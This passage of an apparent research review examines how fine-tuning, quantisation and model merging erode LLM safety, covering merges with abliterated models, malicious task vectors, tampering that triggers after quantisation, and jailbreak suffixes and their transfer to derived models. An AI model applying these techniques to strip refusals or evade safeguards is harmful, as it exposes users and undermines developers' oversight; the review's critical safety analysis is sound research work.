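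Damage can also build up over several rounds of fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues trained three models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, the harmful-compliance rate was 36.7% for Qwen2.5 7B, 44.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.6% for the newer Qwen3 4B, though rates varied widely between stages. These runs also used a higher learning rate than the single-task ones, so the number of tasks may not explain all of the increase. Capping the size of each correction reduced Qwen2.5's average only to 31.2%, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the corrections.

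A developer may not be able to spot the risky examples by reading them. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that He and colleagues (2024) weakened safety by training on harmless examples selected because they resembled harmful data in the model's internal representations or gradients. Capability tests may not reveal the loss of safety either. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests how models hold up under fine-tuning and tampering, reports that harmless fine-tuning raised harmfulness with minimal loss of capability.

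Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, found much less damage. They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights on harmless conversations, producing 264 versions. They discarded 29 that failed to run or had become much worse at conversation, and tested each of the other 235 with 330 harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell by 2.58 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. Gemma was the only one of the four models whose own average fell significantly. Before fine-tuning, the shares were 93.9% for Llama 3, 92.1% for Gemma, 83.9% for Qwen2.5 and 55.2% for Mistral.

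The training method made a clear difference to safety. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, tended to preserve safety or slightly improve it. So did IA3, which only rescales some of the model's internal signals. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning more often reduced safety. These two methods train artificial tokens that go in front of the user's request and leave the model's weights unchanged, so a merge has no weight changes to pass on. They are also rare, since 96% of the roughly 50,000 published adapters whose settings Taraghi and colleagues collected used LoRA.

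LoRA alone can't explain why these results are much milder, because Bach and colleagues also used it in their four-task runs. The training data are a more likely reason. Taraghi and colleagues used filtered conversations whose answers came largely from other chat models, and so resembled what the models being fine-tuned would write. Their LoRA adapters were also an eighth the size of Bach and colleagues'. The subject of the data seems to matter less, since training on programming examples lowered safety overall, but not significantly more or less than matched training on conversations.

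### How close fine-tuning brings a model to the edge

The safety basin, the region of weight space in which a model stays safe, is much narrower in some directions than in others. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B stayed safe over a long distance along what they call the alignment direction, which runs from the base model's weights to the chat model's. The model became unsafe quickly in the direction that fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the weights.

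Their own measurements count against their further claim that any change at right angles to the alignment direction is dangerous. The cosine similarity with the alignment direction was about 0.0006 for harmful fine-tuning and 0.0085 for random directions, or angles of 89.96 and 89.5 degrees. Random changes are therefore also at almost exactly right angles to it, yet Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate them well. Harmful fine-tuning must be dangerous because of something more specific than its angle to the alignment direction.

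Even if a small weight change in a harmful direction would make a fine-tuned model unsafe, the model could stay safe after quantisation, because rounding errors are close to random. It is more useful to know whether fine-tuning also makes a model less tolerant of random changes.

The VISAGE scores from Bach and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning also makes a model lose refusals faster as its weights change. VISAGE averages a model's safety margin over random changes to its weights. If fine-tuning raised harmful compliance by 10 points across all those changes, VISAGE would fall by 10. A larger fall means that refusals are also less robust to weight changes.

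| Model and training examples | Rise in harmful compliance | Fall in VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, largest corrections | 16.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 10.6 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, middling corrections | 3.7 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest corrections | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 6.6 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middling corrections | 1.7 | 8.4 |

VISAGE fell by more than harmful compliance rose in all six cases. The comparison is rough, because the two measurements may not have used the same requests and VISAGE leaves out points where the model fails completely. Still, the models in the rows for middling corrections would appear little changed on a refusal test, although they had lost a good part of their margin. Quantising one of them could then remove refusals that the original would have kept, and only the fourth test described above would show why.

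### Fine-tuning a model that is already quantised

QLoRA reverses the usual order by training an adapter on top of a model that is already quantised. The adapter can learn to compensate for rounding errors that hurt the training task, but training doesn't target errors that affect refusals unless the data include refusals.

The *Q-resafe* test of QLoRA lacked a full-precision model trained on the same data, so it can't show whether quantisation made the fine-tuning more harmful. Le made that comparison, but with harmful data. He trained LoRA adapters on the full-precision and GPTQ versions of the Llama 2 7B chat model, using 1,000 examples of summarising dialogue and 100 harmful ones. Afterwards the full-precision model fulfilled 89.4% of harmful requests and the quantised one 83.7%. If the test used 520 requests, as the percentages suggest, the margin of error on the difference is about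 4 points, so the quantised model may have lost slightly less of its safety training. But Le gives no rates from before the fine-tuning, and with this many harmful examples both models refused few requests, so the test would not reveal a small effect of quantisation under ordinary training.

Le also credits Kharinaev and colleagues with finding that QLoRA and another quantisation-aware method produced particularly unsafe models, sometimes less safe than uncensored ones. The version of their paper discussed earlier tested only post-training methods, so this finding presumably comes from a different version. A controlled experiment would train full-precision and 4-bit copies of one model on the same harmless data and test both copies before and after training.

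### Fine-tuned models on public sites

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers built for experiments. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) instead compared twenty published derivatives with the chat models they were supposed to descend from. Its safety score averages five sets of tests, some of which use jailbreaks, so the figures are not plain harmful-compliance rates. A negative loss means the derivatives were safer on average.

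| Original chat model | Derivatives tested | Mean loss of safety, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | 2.3 |

Much of the loss in the first row probably comes from models that weren't built on the safety-trained chat model. One of the eight derivatives is the pretrained Llama base, which never went through the chat model's safety training. In the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, its weights differ from the chat model's by 18.3%. Two of the fine-tunes also differ by 18.3%, while the other five differ by between 0.9% and 3.8%. Those two almost certainly started from the pretrained base. Without these three models, the mean loss drops from 4.9 points to 0.9. A three-way comparison can therefore mislead if the tester picks the wrong original model.

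The average change in safety for Qwen3 1.7B is small, but individual fine-tunes caused large changes in both directions. A coding fine-tune lost 13.5 points of safety, while a fine-tune for using software tools gained 18.5. The tool-use model also refused far more harmless requests, so its gain partly reflects a loss of usefulness.

Differences of a few points mean little in this audit. All three model judges agreed on only 22.4% of answers. A version of Llama 3.2 1B edited to remove refusals scored just 1.9 points below the original, so either the edit had largely failed or losing refusals hardly affects the score. Han and Takahashi also chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages don't show how much safety a typical published fine-tune has lost.

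An older survey, *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024), also found changes in both directions. A version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for German produced fewer toxic answers than the original, while one fine-tuned for Chinese produced more. However, toxic wording is different from helping with a harmful request, which a model can do politely.

Many published models have had their refusals removed deliberately. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face in data up to early March 2026. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, often by quantising it. Comparing one of those quantised copies with the developer's release would show a large loss of safety, but nearly all of that loss was already present in the uncensored parent.

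## Safety test results for merged models at different merge ratios

The best-known study of merging and safety tested merges that included an unsafe model, but some later papers cite it as evidence that merging only safe models can produce an unsafe one.

### Merges with an unsafe parent

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, merged general chat models with models that other people had fine-tuned for a subject. They paired Mistral 7B v0.2 with MAmmoTH-2 7B, a science and mathematics model, and Llama 3 8B with OpenBioLLM 8B, a biomedical model. Each model answered 1,733 unsafe requests from the public BeaverTails dataset, and Llama Guard 2 labelled the answers safe or unsafe.

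Hammoud and colleagues merged models with TIES, DARE-TIES (DARE's random deletion followed by TIES) and SLERP, which moves from one model's weights to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line. They chose the coefficients either by trying a fixed grid of values or with EvoMM, an automatic search that repeatedly varies the best merges found so far. They also tried LM-Cocktail, a weighted average that gives more weight to the models that do best on sample questions. In the runs below, the automatic methods were guided by questions on the expert's subject only.

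| Share of answers rated safe | Mistral and MAmmoTH-2 | Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat parent | 91.5% | 97.9% |
| Expert parent | 64.8% | 48.3% |
| TIES, grid | 72.7% | 89.3% |
| DARE-TIES, grid | 72.9% | 89.3% |
| SLERP, grid | 75.1% | 82.3% |
| TIES, EvoMM | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| DARE-TIES, EvoMM | 60.6% | 80.1% |
| SLERP, EvoMM | 71.9% | 86.0% |
| LM-Cocktail | 72.5% | 92.6% |

Every Mistral merge was less safe than its parents' average (78%), but every Llama merge was safer than its parents' average (73%). The paper's subtitle, *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, therefore fits the Mistral results better than the Llama results.

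Hammoud and colleagues' results can't show how safety depends on the merge ratio, because for each method they report only the merge with the best subject accuracy, and their results tables omit its coefficients. Choosing by subject accuracy probably favoured merges that gave more weight to the expert model and were therefore more likely to answer harmful requests.

Some merged models were less safe than any of their parents. In the clearest case, which added a third parent, WizardMath 7B, to the first pair, the parents gave safe answers to 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0% of the requests, while the two EvoMM merges did so for 49.1% and 48.3%. Both merges still scored about as well as their parents on two general reasoning tests, so they had not lost their general reasoning ability. Hammoud and colleagues found the same pattern in a seven-model merge published on Hugging Face, which had over 3,000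 downloads by June 2024. Its parents scored between 61.8% and 93.0% on safety, and the merge scored 53.0%.

### Whether safe parents can have unsafe children

In the 2024 experiments by Hammoud and colleagues, every merge had at least one parent that gave unsafe answers to 35% or more of the requests. The experiments therefore don't show that merges can be highly misaligned "even when each component model is individually safe", although Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) cite them for that claim in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*. In their next sentence, Roy and colleagues attribute the misalignment to a single misaligned expert, which is a fair summary of the experiments.

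A weaker version of the claim holds. Song and Zheng warn that merged models may behave unsafely in ways their parents did not, and the three-parent and seven-parent merges were less safe than any of their parents. But in those cases merging worsened an existing problem rather than creating one from safe models.

The most direct test of merging safe models comes from *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), a paper mainly about jailbreaks. It merged five task-specific models descended from safety-trained bases in all ten possible pairs. The rate of harmful compliance with plainly worded AdvBench requests stayed near zero in every merge. AdvBench is an easy test for a well-trained model, so it could have missed small losses in safety. The result also assumes that no one has tampered with the parent models. Ma and colleagues cite several 2026 papers on attackers who plant malicious task vectors,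 including *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*.

### SkillSafe-Bench at five coefficients

Ma and colleagues varied the coefficient in SkillSafe-Bench. They added each of two task vectors separately to three chat models, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. The first vector, a mathematics skill, came from their own LoRA training on a public set of worked problems. The second came from a public abliterated version of the same model, labelled "uncensored" in the tables. With four merging methods and five coefficients, this gave 120 merged models.

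Each model answered the 400 HarmBench requests with no jailbreak added, and an answer counted as harmful only if both classifiers labelled it harmful. The table gives harmful-compliance rates, averaged here over the four methods.

| Model and added vector | Unmerged | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 20% | 17% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
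| Mistral 7B v0.3, mathematics | 48% | 51% | 61% | 65% | 66% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, uncensored | 20% | 26% | 33% | 47% | 58% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored | 17% | 19% | 24% | 30% | 39% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, uncensored | 48% | 51% | 57% | 60% | 62% | 64% |

The models in the last column are barely merged, because adding the whole task vector to the original model reproduces the fine-tuned model, except for whatever TIES and DARE discard. Each row therefore moves from the original model towards the fine-tuned one, and a coefficient of 0.2 is equivalent to a weighted average of 80% original model and 20% fine-tuned model.

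In the uncensored rows, harmful compliance rose steadily as the unsafe parent's share grew, with no sudden jump. For Llama, the rise was slow at first. The merge at 0.6 fulfilled 30% of the requests, compared with the 39% expected from a linear rise, and the last fifth of the range added 15 points. The uncensored Qwen merge at 0.6 still scored 0.80 on GSM8K, the same as the original model.

### Why mathematics seemed to make two models safer

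Merging the mathematics skill into Qwen and Llama apparently halved their harmful-compliance rates. But Ma and colleagues attribute most of the drop to scoring, especially the scoring of copyright requests, which ask a model to reproduce a protected text.

For copyright requests, HarmBench's rule compares the answer with the real text and counts it as harmful only if the two largely match. Ma and colleagues instead judged these answers with the same two classifiers they used for the other requests. A classifier may flag an answer that tries to supply song lyrics even if the model has made them up. On a random subset of 50 requests, 13 of them about copyright, the two classifiers flagged 21% of the copyright answers from the original and mathematics-merged models, while HarmBench's rule flagged none. So if the original model tries to supply copyrighted text more often than the merged model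 does, it looks less safe even though neither has reproduced any.

This explanation is plausible, but the published figures aren't enough to show how much of the gain it accounts for. If copyright requests also make up 26% of the full set, the classifiers would have to flag nearly 40% of the original model's copyright answers and none of the merged model's to explain Qwen's whole 10-point fall. Ma and colleagues don't give the rates for the full set separately.

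In their other tests, merging a mathematics skill into three more models at a coefficient of 0.6 produced no improvement in any of them, which also suggests that the gain isn't a general effect.

| | Unmerged | Mathematics | Uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 2% | 14% |

The 14B Qwen model's rise of 6 points is larger than its margin of error of about 4. Ma and colleagues describe strongly safety-trained models as tolerating harmless merges, and that is roughly right, but this one paid a small price. (A low rate on plain requests also says little about jailbreaks, as their own adaptive attacks on Gemma and Qwen showed.)

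### The loss in Mistral

On Mistral 7B, the mathematics vector did as much harm as the uncensored vector. The model at a coefficient of 1.0 is just the mathematics fine-tune, and it fulfilled 65% of the requests, so the damage came from fine-tuning on harmless data, as in the previous section, and merging passed it on. Ma and colleagues instead argue that any merge easily disturbs weak safety training. A coefficient of 0.4 was enough to produce about four-fifths of the rise in fulfilled requests.

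This result weakens the earlier prediction based on the geometry of task vectors. The mathematics vector for Mistral has only about 0.1% of its squared length in the directions that Ma and colleagues associate with refusal, the same as for Qwen and Llama, yet it still added 17 points. Low overlap is evidence that a vector doesn't weaken refusal in the way abliteration does, but it supports little beyond that.

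Results from three uncensored models merged into Qwen2.5 7B at a coefficient of 0.6 support the same conclusion. The last column shows the rate expected from linear interpolation between the parent models' rates.

| Uncensored parent | Overlap with refusal directions | Parent's rate | Merge's rate | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated, as in the main grid | 99% | 61% | 46% | 44% |
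| Fine-tuned to comply | 0.1% | 63% | 47% | 46% |
| Abliterated by another method | 32% | 68% | 62% | 49% |

The first two parents had nearly opposite overlaps but damaged safety equally. How readily the uncensored parent complied with harmful requests predicted the damage better than overlap did, though the third merge was almost as unsafe as its uncensored parent with only 60% of the vector.

### Agreement between merging methods

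In the main grid, the four merging methods' results never differed by more than 3.5 points at the same coefficient. Ma and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the task vector, not the merging method. But their design made agreement very likely, because each merge used only one task vector, and TIES and DARE are mainly meant to resolve conflicts between several.

With a single vector, linear averaging and task arithmetic are also the same calculation, so their results should be identical, but they differ by up to 2.6 points. If Ma and colleagues used the standard definitions, that gap must come from numerical details or the judges, so it can serve as an estimate of the noise in the grid.

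### Whole, diluted and subtracted safety training

Most of these results make sense once one asks what a merge does to the changes from safety training. Call those changes s, so that

chat model = pretrained model + s

The mathematics merges add a skill vector, scaled by λ, to the chat model. This gives pretrained + s + λ × skill, where s is the difference between the chat and pretrained models, so s stays intact. The mathematics vector worked against refusal in Mistral but had little or no such effect in Llama and the smaller Qwen.

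Averaging the chat model with its pretrained version dilutes s, giving pretrained + αs, where α is the chat model's share.

Adding an uncensored model's task vector subtracts from s. For example, adding 60% of an abliterated model's task vector cancels about 60% of the part of the weights that produces refusals. Song and Zheng point out that subtracting the whole safety vector can turn a safety-trained model back into an unaligned one. In a merge of two models, dilution and subtraction have the same effect, because giving the unsafe model a share λ leaves the safe one with 1 − λ.

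They come apart when there are several vectors. Suppose two experts were both trained from the pretrained model, without safety data. Measured from the chat model, each of their task vectors contains −s as well as the skill. Adding both gives

pretrained + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) × s + λ₁ × skill₁ + λ₂ × skill₂

With both coefficients at 0.6, the factor in front of s is −0.2, so the merge goes past the pretrained model in the opposite direction from safety training. This may be how Hammoud and colleagues got a merged model that was less safe than all three of its parents, since they measured task vectors from the chat model and their grid for three models allowed coefficients as high as 1.0. This explanation is uncertain because TIES does more than add vectors and the coefficients of that merge are unknown.

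### A worked example of dilution

In the earlier example, safety fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.40 to 0.50. If the safety-trained parent has a share α of the merge, the merged weight is 0.40 + 0.10α, so it increases linearly with α.

Whether a model refuses depends on which of several competing openings it generates, and it turns their scores into probabilities with an S-shaped function. Suppose that the score in favour of refusing (the log-odds) also rises linearly with α, and equals 8α − 3 for a blatant request and 8α − 5 for a borderline one. The probability of refusal is then 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

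| Safe parent's share | Merged weight | Safety shift kept | Refusal, blatant request | Refusal, borderline request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 0.425 | 25% | 27% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 0.475 | 75% | 95% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 100% | 99% | 95% |

Removing the first quarter of the safety shift lowers the chance of refusal by 4 points on the blatant request and 22 on the borderline one. Removing the second quarter lowers it by a further 22 and 46 points, respectively. If the software always picks the likelier opening, the model always refuses the blatant request when more than 0.375 of the shift remains and never refuses it when less remains. For the borderline request, the threshold is 0.625.

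The results from SkillSafe-Bench and from Peng and colleagues need not conflict, because a test set mixes requests that switch at many different merge ratios. If those ratios are spread out, the overall rate changes gradually even though each request flips abruptly, which would produce curves like those in SkillSafe-Bench. If most requests are blatant, the rate stays flat near the safe parent and then drops, as Peng and colleagues found between the Llama 2 base and chat models.

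The numbers in the example are invented. In a real model, each layer feeds into the next, so even the score in favour of refusing may not change linearly with the merge ratio.

Merging can also dilute fine-tuning changes that weaken safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) averages a fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from. If fine-tuning had lowered the weight above from 0.50 to 0.44, an even average would raise it to 0.47.

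*BYOL* (2026) reports a similar benefit for models adapted to Chichewa and Māori. The adapted models had the worst scores for bias and toxicity in English, but after they were merged with Gemma 3's chat version, their scores closely matched the chat version's. Each merge gave the adapted model a weight of 0.6, chosen for accuracy in both languages. The project tested other weights for accuracy but not for safety.

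### Merging back towards the pretrained model

Merging a chat model with its own pretrained version is the purest test of dilution. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) used such merges to try to correct the overconfidence and overly similar answers that chat training causes. The merges used SLERP, which is almost the same as plain averaging when the models' weights are this close.

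To measure the effect on safety, they varied the chat model's share of the merge from 0.1 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. ToxiGen tests how a model deals with hateful statements, and a higher score is safer. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, and a higher score is less safe.

| Chat model's share | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
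|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0 (pretrained model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed, as one would expect, because models learn most such facts in pretraining and a test of knowledge doesn't involve refusing.

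Toxicity scores fell sharply when the pretrained model had a share of just 10%, by 28 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. This drop could not have been predicted from the dilution example or from the flat stretch that Peng and colleagues found at the chat end for Llama 2. Gemma's other abilities changed much more gradually. With a share of 0.8, it still scored 67% for following instructions, compared with 77% for the chat model and 19% for the pretrained one.

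The scores of two unrelated models drop sharply at the same point, which suggests that the test set-up may have contributed. For example, if Hu and colleagues used a different template for the original chat models than for the merges, the change in score at the first step would include the effect of the template. Gemma also scored exactly 43.2 at four different shares, as could happen if it gave the same answer to every question in a yes-or-no test. These results are therefore weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Neither test measures refusals, so the results don't directly show how the models respond to harmful requests.

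### The "Safety Floor" argument

Hu and colleagues call the pretrained model a "Safety Floor". They argue that merging a chat model with its pretrained version adds no new risk because anyone can already download the pretrained model, and that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe" as that model.

The paper's table doesn't support this. All nine Qwen merges scored below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, at 57.8 to 59.3 compared with 60.3. The gaps are small and could be noise, particularly as neighbouring merges share most of their weights and are likely to make similar errors. On WMDP, all nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges scored worse than the pretrained model, though by at most 2.6 points. Most of the cases examined are therefore consistent with a guarantee only if these differences are noise, which is too weak a basis for claiming one.

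There is also no mathematical reason why a merged model must be at least as safe as its less safe parent. Its weights lie between those of its parents, but its behaviour need not. Hu and colleagues report merges that are more accurate than both parents, and safety could similarly fall below that of both.

A more practical objection is that the pretrained model is a poor baseline for harm because it follows instructions badly. A merge could comply with harmful requests just as often as the pretrained model but give far more capable answers. Gemma's merge at 0.8 solved 53% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the chat model and 16% for the pretrained model.

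The argument is stronger when applied only to people with bad intentions. They can download both models and make the merge themselves, so publishing it saves them little work. But most people who download a merge will expect something like the chat model, so the chat model is the right comparison for them.

### Equal ratios with unequal task vectors

The merge ratio also doesn't measure how large each parent's changes are. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to refuse jailbreak prompts from a fixed public list and another to grade how harmful a medical request is. The first refused 88.0% of the jailbreak prompts and the second 0.8%, so linear interpolation would predict 44% for an even merge. The four even merges refused between 81% and 85%.

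The refusal version had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading version on 9,000. In every layer, the refusal task vector was four to five times as long as the other, so half of it was still much larger than half of the grading vector. The merges almost completely lost the ability to grade. (The grading version's 0.8% doesn't mean that it helped with the other 99%, since its training taught it to answer with a grade.)

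Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal version on only 9,000 examples. Before merging, it now refused 77.0% of the prompts, and the results of the equal-ratio merges varied more.

| Method | Refusals, full data | Refusals, equal data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 81.1% | 58.8% |
| SLERP | 81.2% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| DARE-TIES | 85.3% | 29.2% |

Refusals fell more in every merge than in the parent, which supports the idea that vector size matters. But vector size can't be the only factor, because three of the four merges still failed to grade requests. The experiment also covers only one small model and one merge ratio.

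The 40-point gap between TIES and DARE-TIES is just as important. With two task vectors of more similar size, the merged model refused most of the prompts under one method and fewer than a third under the other. In SkillSafe-Bench, where each merge had only one task vector, the choice of method made almost no difference.

Other abilities also follow a curve as the merge ratio changes. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) merged ordinary chat models with versions trained to reason at length. Accuracy and the amount of reasoning changed slowly while the reasoning model's share was low, and the paper describes "non-linear phase changes" overall. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) made the same kind of merge and calls the response predictable and monotonic. Both can be right, since a curve can rise throughout but rise mostly in one stretch. A developer who has tested a merged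 model's refusals at one ratio has reason to test again after even a small change in the ratio.

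## Whether jailbreak vulnerabilities survive quantisation and merging

Most of the refusal rates so far come from plainly worded requests, so they don't show how quantisation or merging affects a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks. Researchers have studied this with three kinds of test, which can give opposite results for the same two models.

A tester can try the parent model's jailbreaks unchanged on the quantised or merged child, or search the child for new ones. The tester can also look for jailbreaks that work on the child but not on the parent, which a developer who tests only the parent would miss.

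### Old and new jailbreaks on a quantised model

Belkhiter and colleagues tested old and new jailbreaks on quantised versions of Vicuna 13B, using the automated searches PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG. The table gives the attack success rates, as judged by humans.

| | Original model | AWQ, old jailbreaks | GPTQ, old jailbreaks | AWQ, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 94.6% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 85.7% |
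| AutoDAN | 100% | 71.4% | 67.9% | 92.9% |
| GCG | 92.9% | 42.9% | 48.2% | 66.1% |

After quantisation, the success rates of the old jailbreaks fell by 28 to 50 percentage points, which is more than chance can explain even with only 56 questions. But they still worked on 43% to 71% of the questions, so quantisation disabled many jailbreaks without making the model safe.

The most likely reason is that an automated search fits its jailbreak to one model, so the jailbreak can depend on details of that model's weights that 4-bit rounding changes. If so, prompts not fitted to Vicuna should still work after quantisation, and they mostly did. A set of role-play prompts worked on 69.6% of the questions for both the original and the AWQ version, and on 62.5% for the GPTQ version, a difference of four questions. The quantised models also answered slightly more of the plain questions than the original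 (44.6% and 39.3%, compared with 33.9%). Those increases could be chance, but rounding had evidently not made Vicuna more cautious in general.

Selection may account for part of the fall. A search keeps the prompts that worked on the original model. If that model's answers are partly random, a few of those prompts would fail on a second try even without any change to the model. Rerunning the old jailbreaks on the original model would show how many.

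A new search on the AWQ version restored most of the success that PAIR and AutoDAN had lost. They succeeded on five and four fewer questions, respectively, than on the original model, which could be chance. GCG recovered less than half of its loss and stayed 27 percentage points below its original rate. This kind of search may work less well on a 4-bit model, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model has fewer weaknesses.

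Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that quantisation makes a model more robust to old jailbreaks but possibly more vulnerable to direct attacks. The human judgements support only the first claim, since all three searches succeeded less often on the AWQ version than on the original. The second claim rests largely on PAIR, whose success rate rose from 92.9% to 98.2% (three questions) by a keyword rule and from 60.7% to 67.9% (four questions) by a GPT judge.

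The judges' scores also differ on the old jailbreaks. The next table shows how each judge's scores changed from the original model to the AWQ version. The GPT column counts only full compliance.

| | Human judges | Keyword rule | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 94.6% → 66.1% | 92.9% → 58.9% | 60.7% → 28.6% |
| AutoDAN | 100% → 71.4% | 98.2% → 46.4% | 23.2% → 23.2% |
| GCG | 92.9% → 42.9% | 100% → 53.6% | 41.1% → 62.5% |

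Only PAIR shows a fall in all three columns. The GPT judge found no change for AutoDAN and a large rise for GCG. Counting partial compliance doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the GPT judge then counts 96% of the original model's answers to plain questions as compliance, while human judges counted 34%. The human judgements are the most believable, but the size of the protection remains uncertain for AutoDAN and GCG.

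An attacker who can change a model's weights doesn't need a special prompt. In *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025) tampered with models at full precision and then quantised them. Quantising to 8 bits changed the attack's effect by at most 2.5 points, while quantising to 4 bits cut harmful compliance by 45 points in Llama 3.2 3B and 24 in Phi-4-mini. This fits the earlier argument that a coarse grid can partly erase small edits. The two 4-bit models still fulfilled 40% and 62% of harmful requests, compared with 16% and 8% for untampered 4-bit versions. When Zahran and colleagues tampered with the 4-bit models directly, both rates exceeded 80%. As with Vicuna, 4-bit rounding was more effective against attacks made before quantisation than against those made afterwards.

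### A suffix aimed at the quantised model alone

Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a jailbreak suffix, a string of text added to the end of a request, that would make the INT4-quantised version of Qwen3 4B comply while the full-precision model still refused. They used 24 SORRY-Bench requests for the search and tested the suffix on the other 426. The table gives the share of those 426 requests that each version fulfilled, according to the benchmark's own judge.

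| | BF16 | INT4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the suffix | 35.92% | 44.13% | 8.22 points |
| With the suffix | 32.63% | 46.24% | 13.62 points |

The gap grew by 5.4 points, mostly because the full-precision model refused more. It fulfilled 14 fewer requests with the suffix than without it, while the INT4 model fulfilled only nine more. If the four rates are treated as independent, the margin of error on the growth of the gap is about 9 points, so even the widening could be chance. (The true margin is probably smaller, because the same requests appear in all four tests.)

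The suffix came closer to working as intended on the 24 requests used in the search. With it, the INT4 model fulfilled eleven of them instead of seven, and the full-precision model fulfilled five instead of eight. Little of the effect on the INT4 model carried over to new requests.

A keyword rule makes the INT4 model look much more vulnerable than the benchmark's judge does. With the suffix, 80% of the INT4 model's answers contained no stock refusal phrase, compared with 45% of the full-precision model's. In a sample of 64 requests, the number of INT4 answers that opened with "Sure" rose from 2 to 37. But only 46% of the INT4 model's answers were harmful according to the benchmark's judge, so many of these openings led to nothing harmful. This is an exception to the finding by Qi and colleagues that the first few words largely decide what follows, since the suffix changed the opening but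 left most of the content as harmless as before.

Agnihotri and colleagues call the effect modest and acknowledge that the suffix tends to produce superficial compliance. Their summary, that the suffix is benign for the full-precision model and jailbreaks the INT4 version, is too strong for these numbers. They also didn't look for suffixes that jailbreak only the full-precision model. If those are just as easy to find, the result shows that the two versions have somewhat different vulnerabilities, but is no evidence that the quantised one has more.

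A more serious reason to test the quantised file itself is that someone can tamper with a model before release so that it misbehaves only after quantisation.

### From a released model to its fine-tuned versions

Most merges combine fine-tuned models, so a jailbreak for the original release has to survive fine-tuning before merging can affect it. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this for an attacker who can download the released model but has no access to the fine-tuned ones, even to query them. They used the GCG attack to find jailbreaks for several released models, then tried them unchanged on five fine-tuned versions of each model.

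Jailbreaks transferred much better to a fine-tuned model when they were found on the model it was fine-tuned from than when they were found on an unrelated model. The search method was the same for both, so it doesn't explain the difference. If GCG jailbreaks worked on fine-tuned models merely because fine-tuning had weakened their refusals, it would matter less which model they were found on.

Tan and colleagues also found that a simple classifier using only the released model's internal activations could identify which jailbreaks would transfer. At least part of what makes these jailbreaks transfer is therefore present before anyone fine-tunes the model.

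They describe the weakness as inherited from pretraining, but their "pretrained" models are released chat models that have already been through safety training. A model and its fine-tuned versions share both the pretraining and the safety training, so the weak spots could come from either. Comparing two chat models that developers trained separately from the same base model would help to distinguish these two sources.

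### One suffix for merges that the attacker has not seen

Two of the same researchers extended the idea to merging in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*. They fine-tuned six chat models from 2023 and 2024 on five harmless datasets separately, which gave five versions of each model. For each test, they searched for suffixes using merges of three versions, then tried the suffixes on a merge of the other two. They averaged the results over all ten possible pairs.

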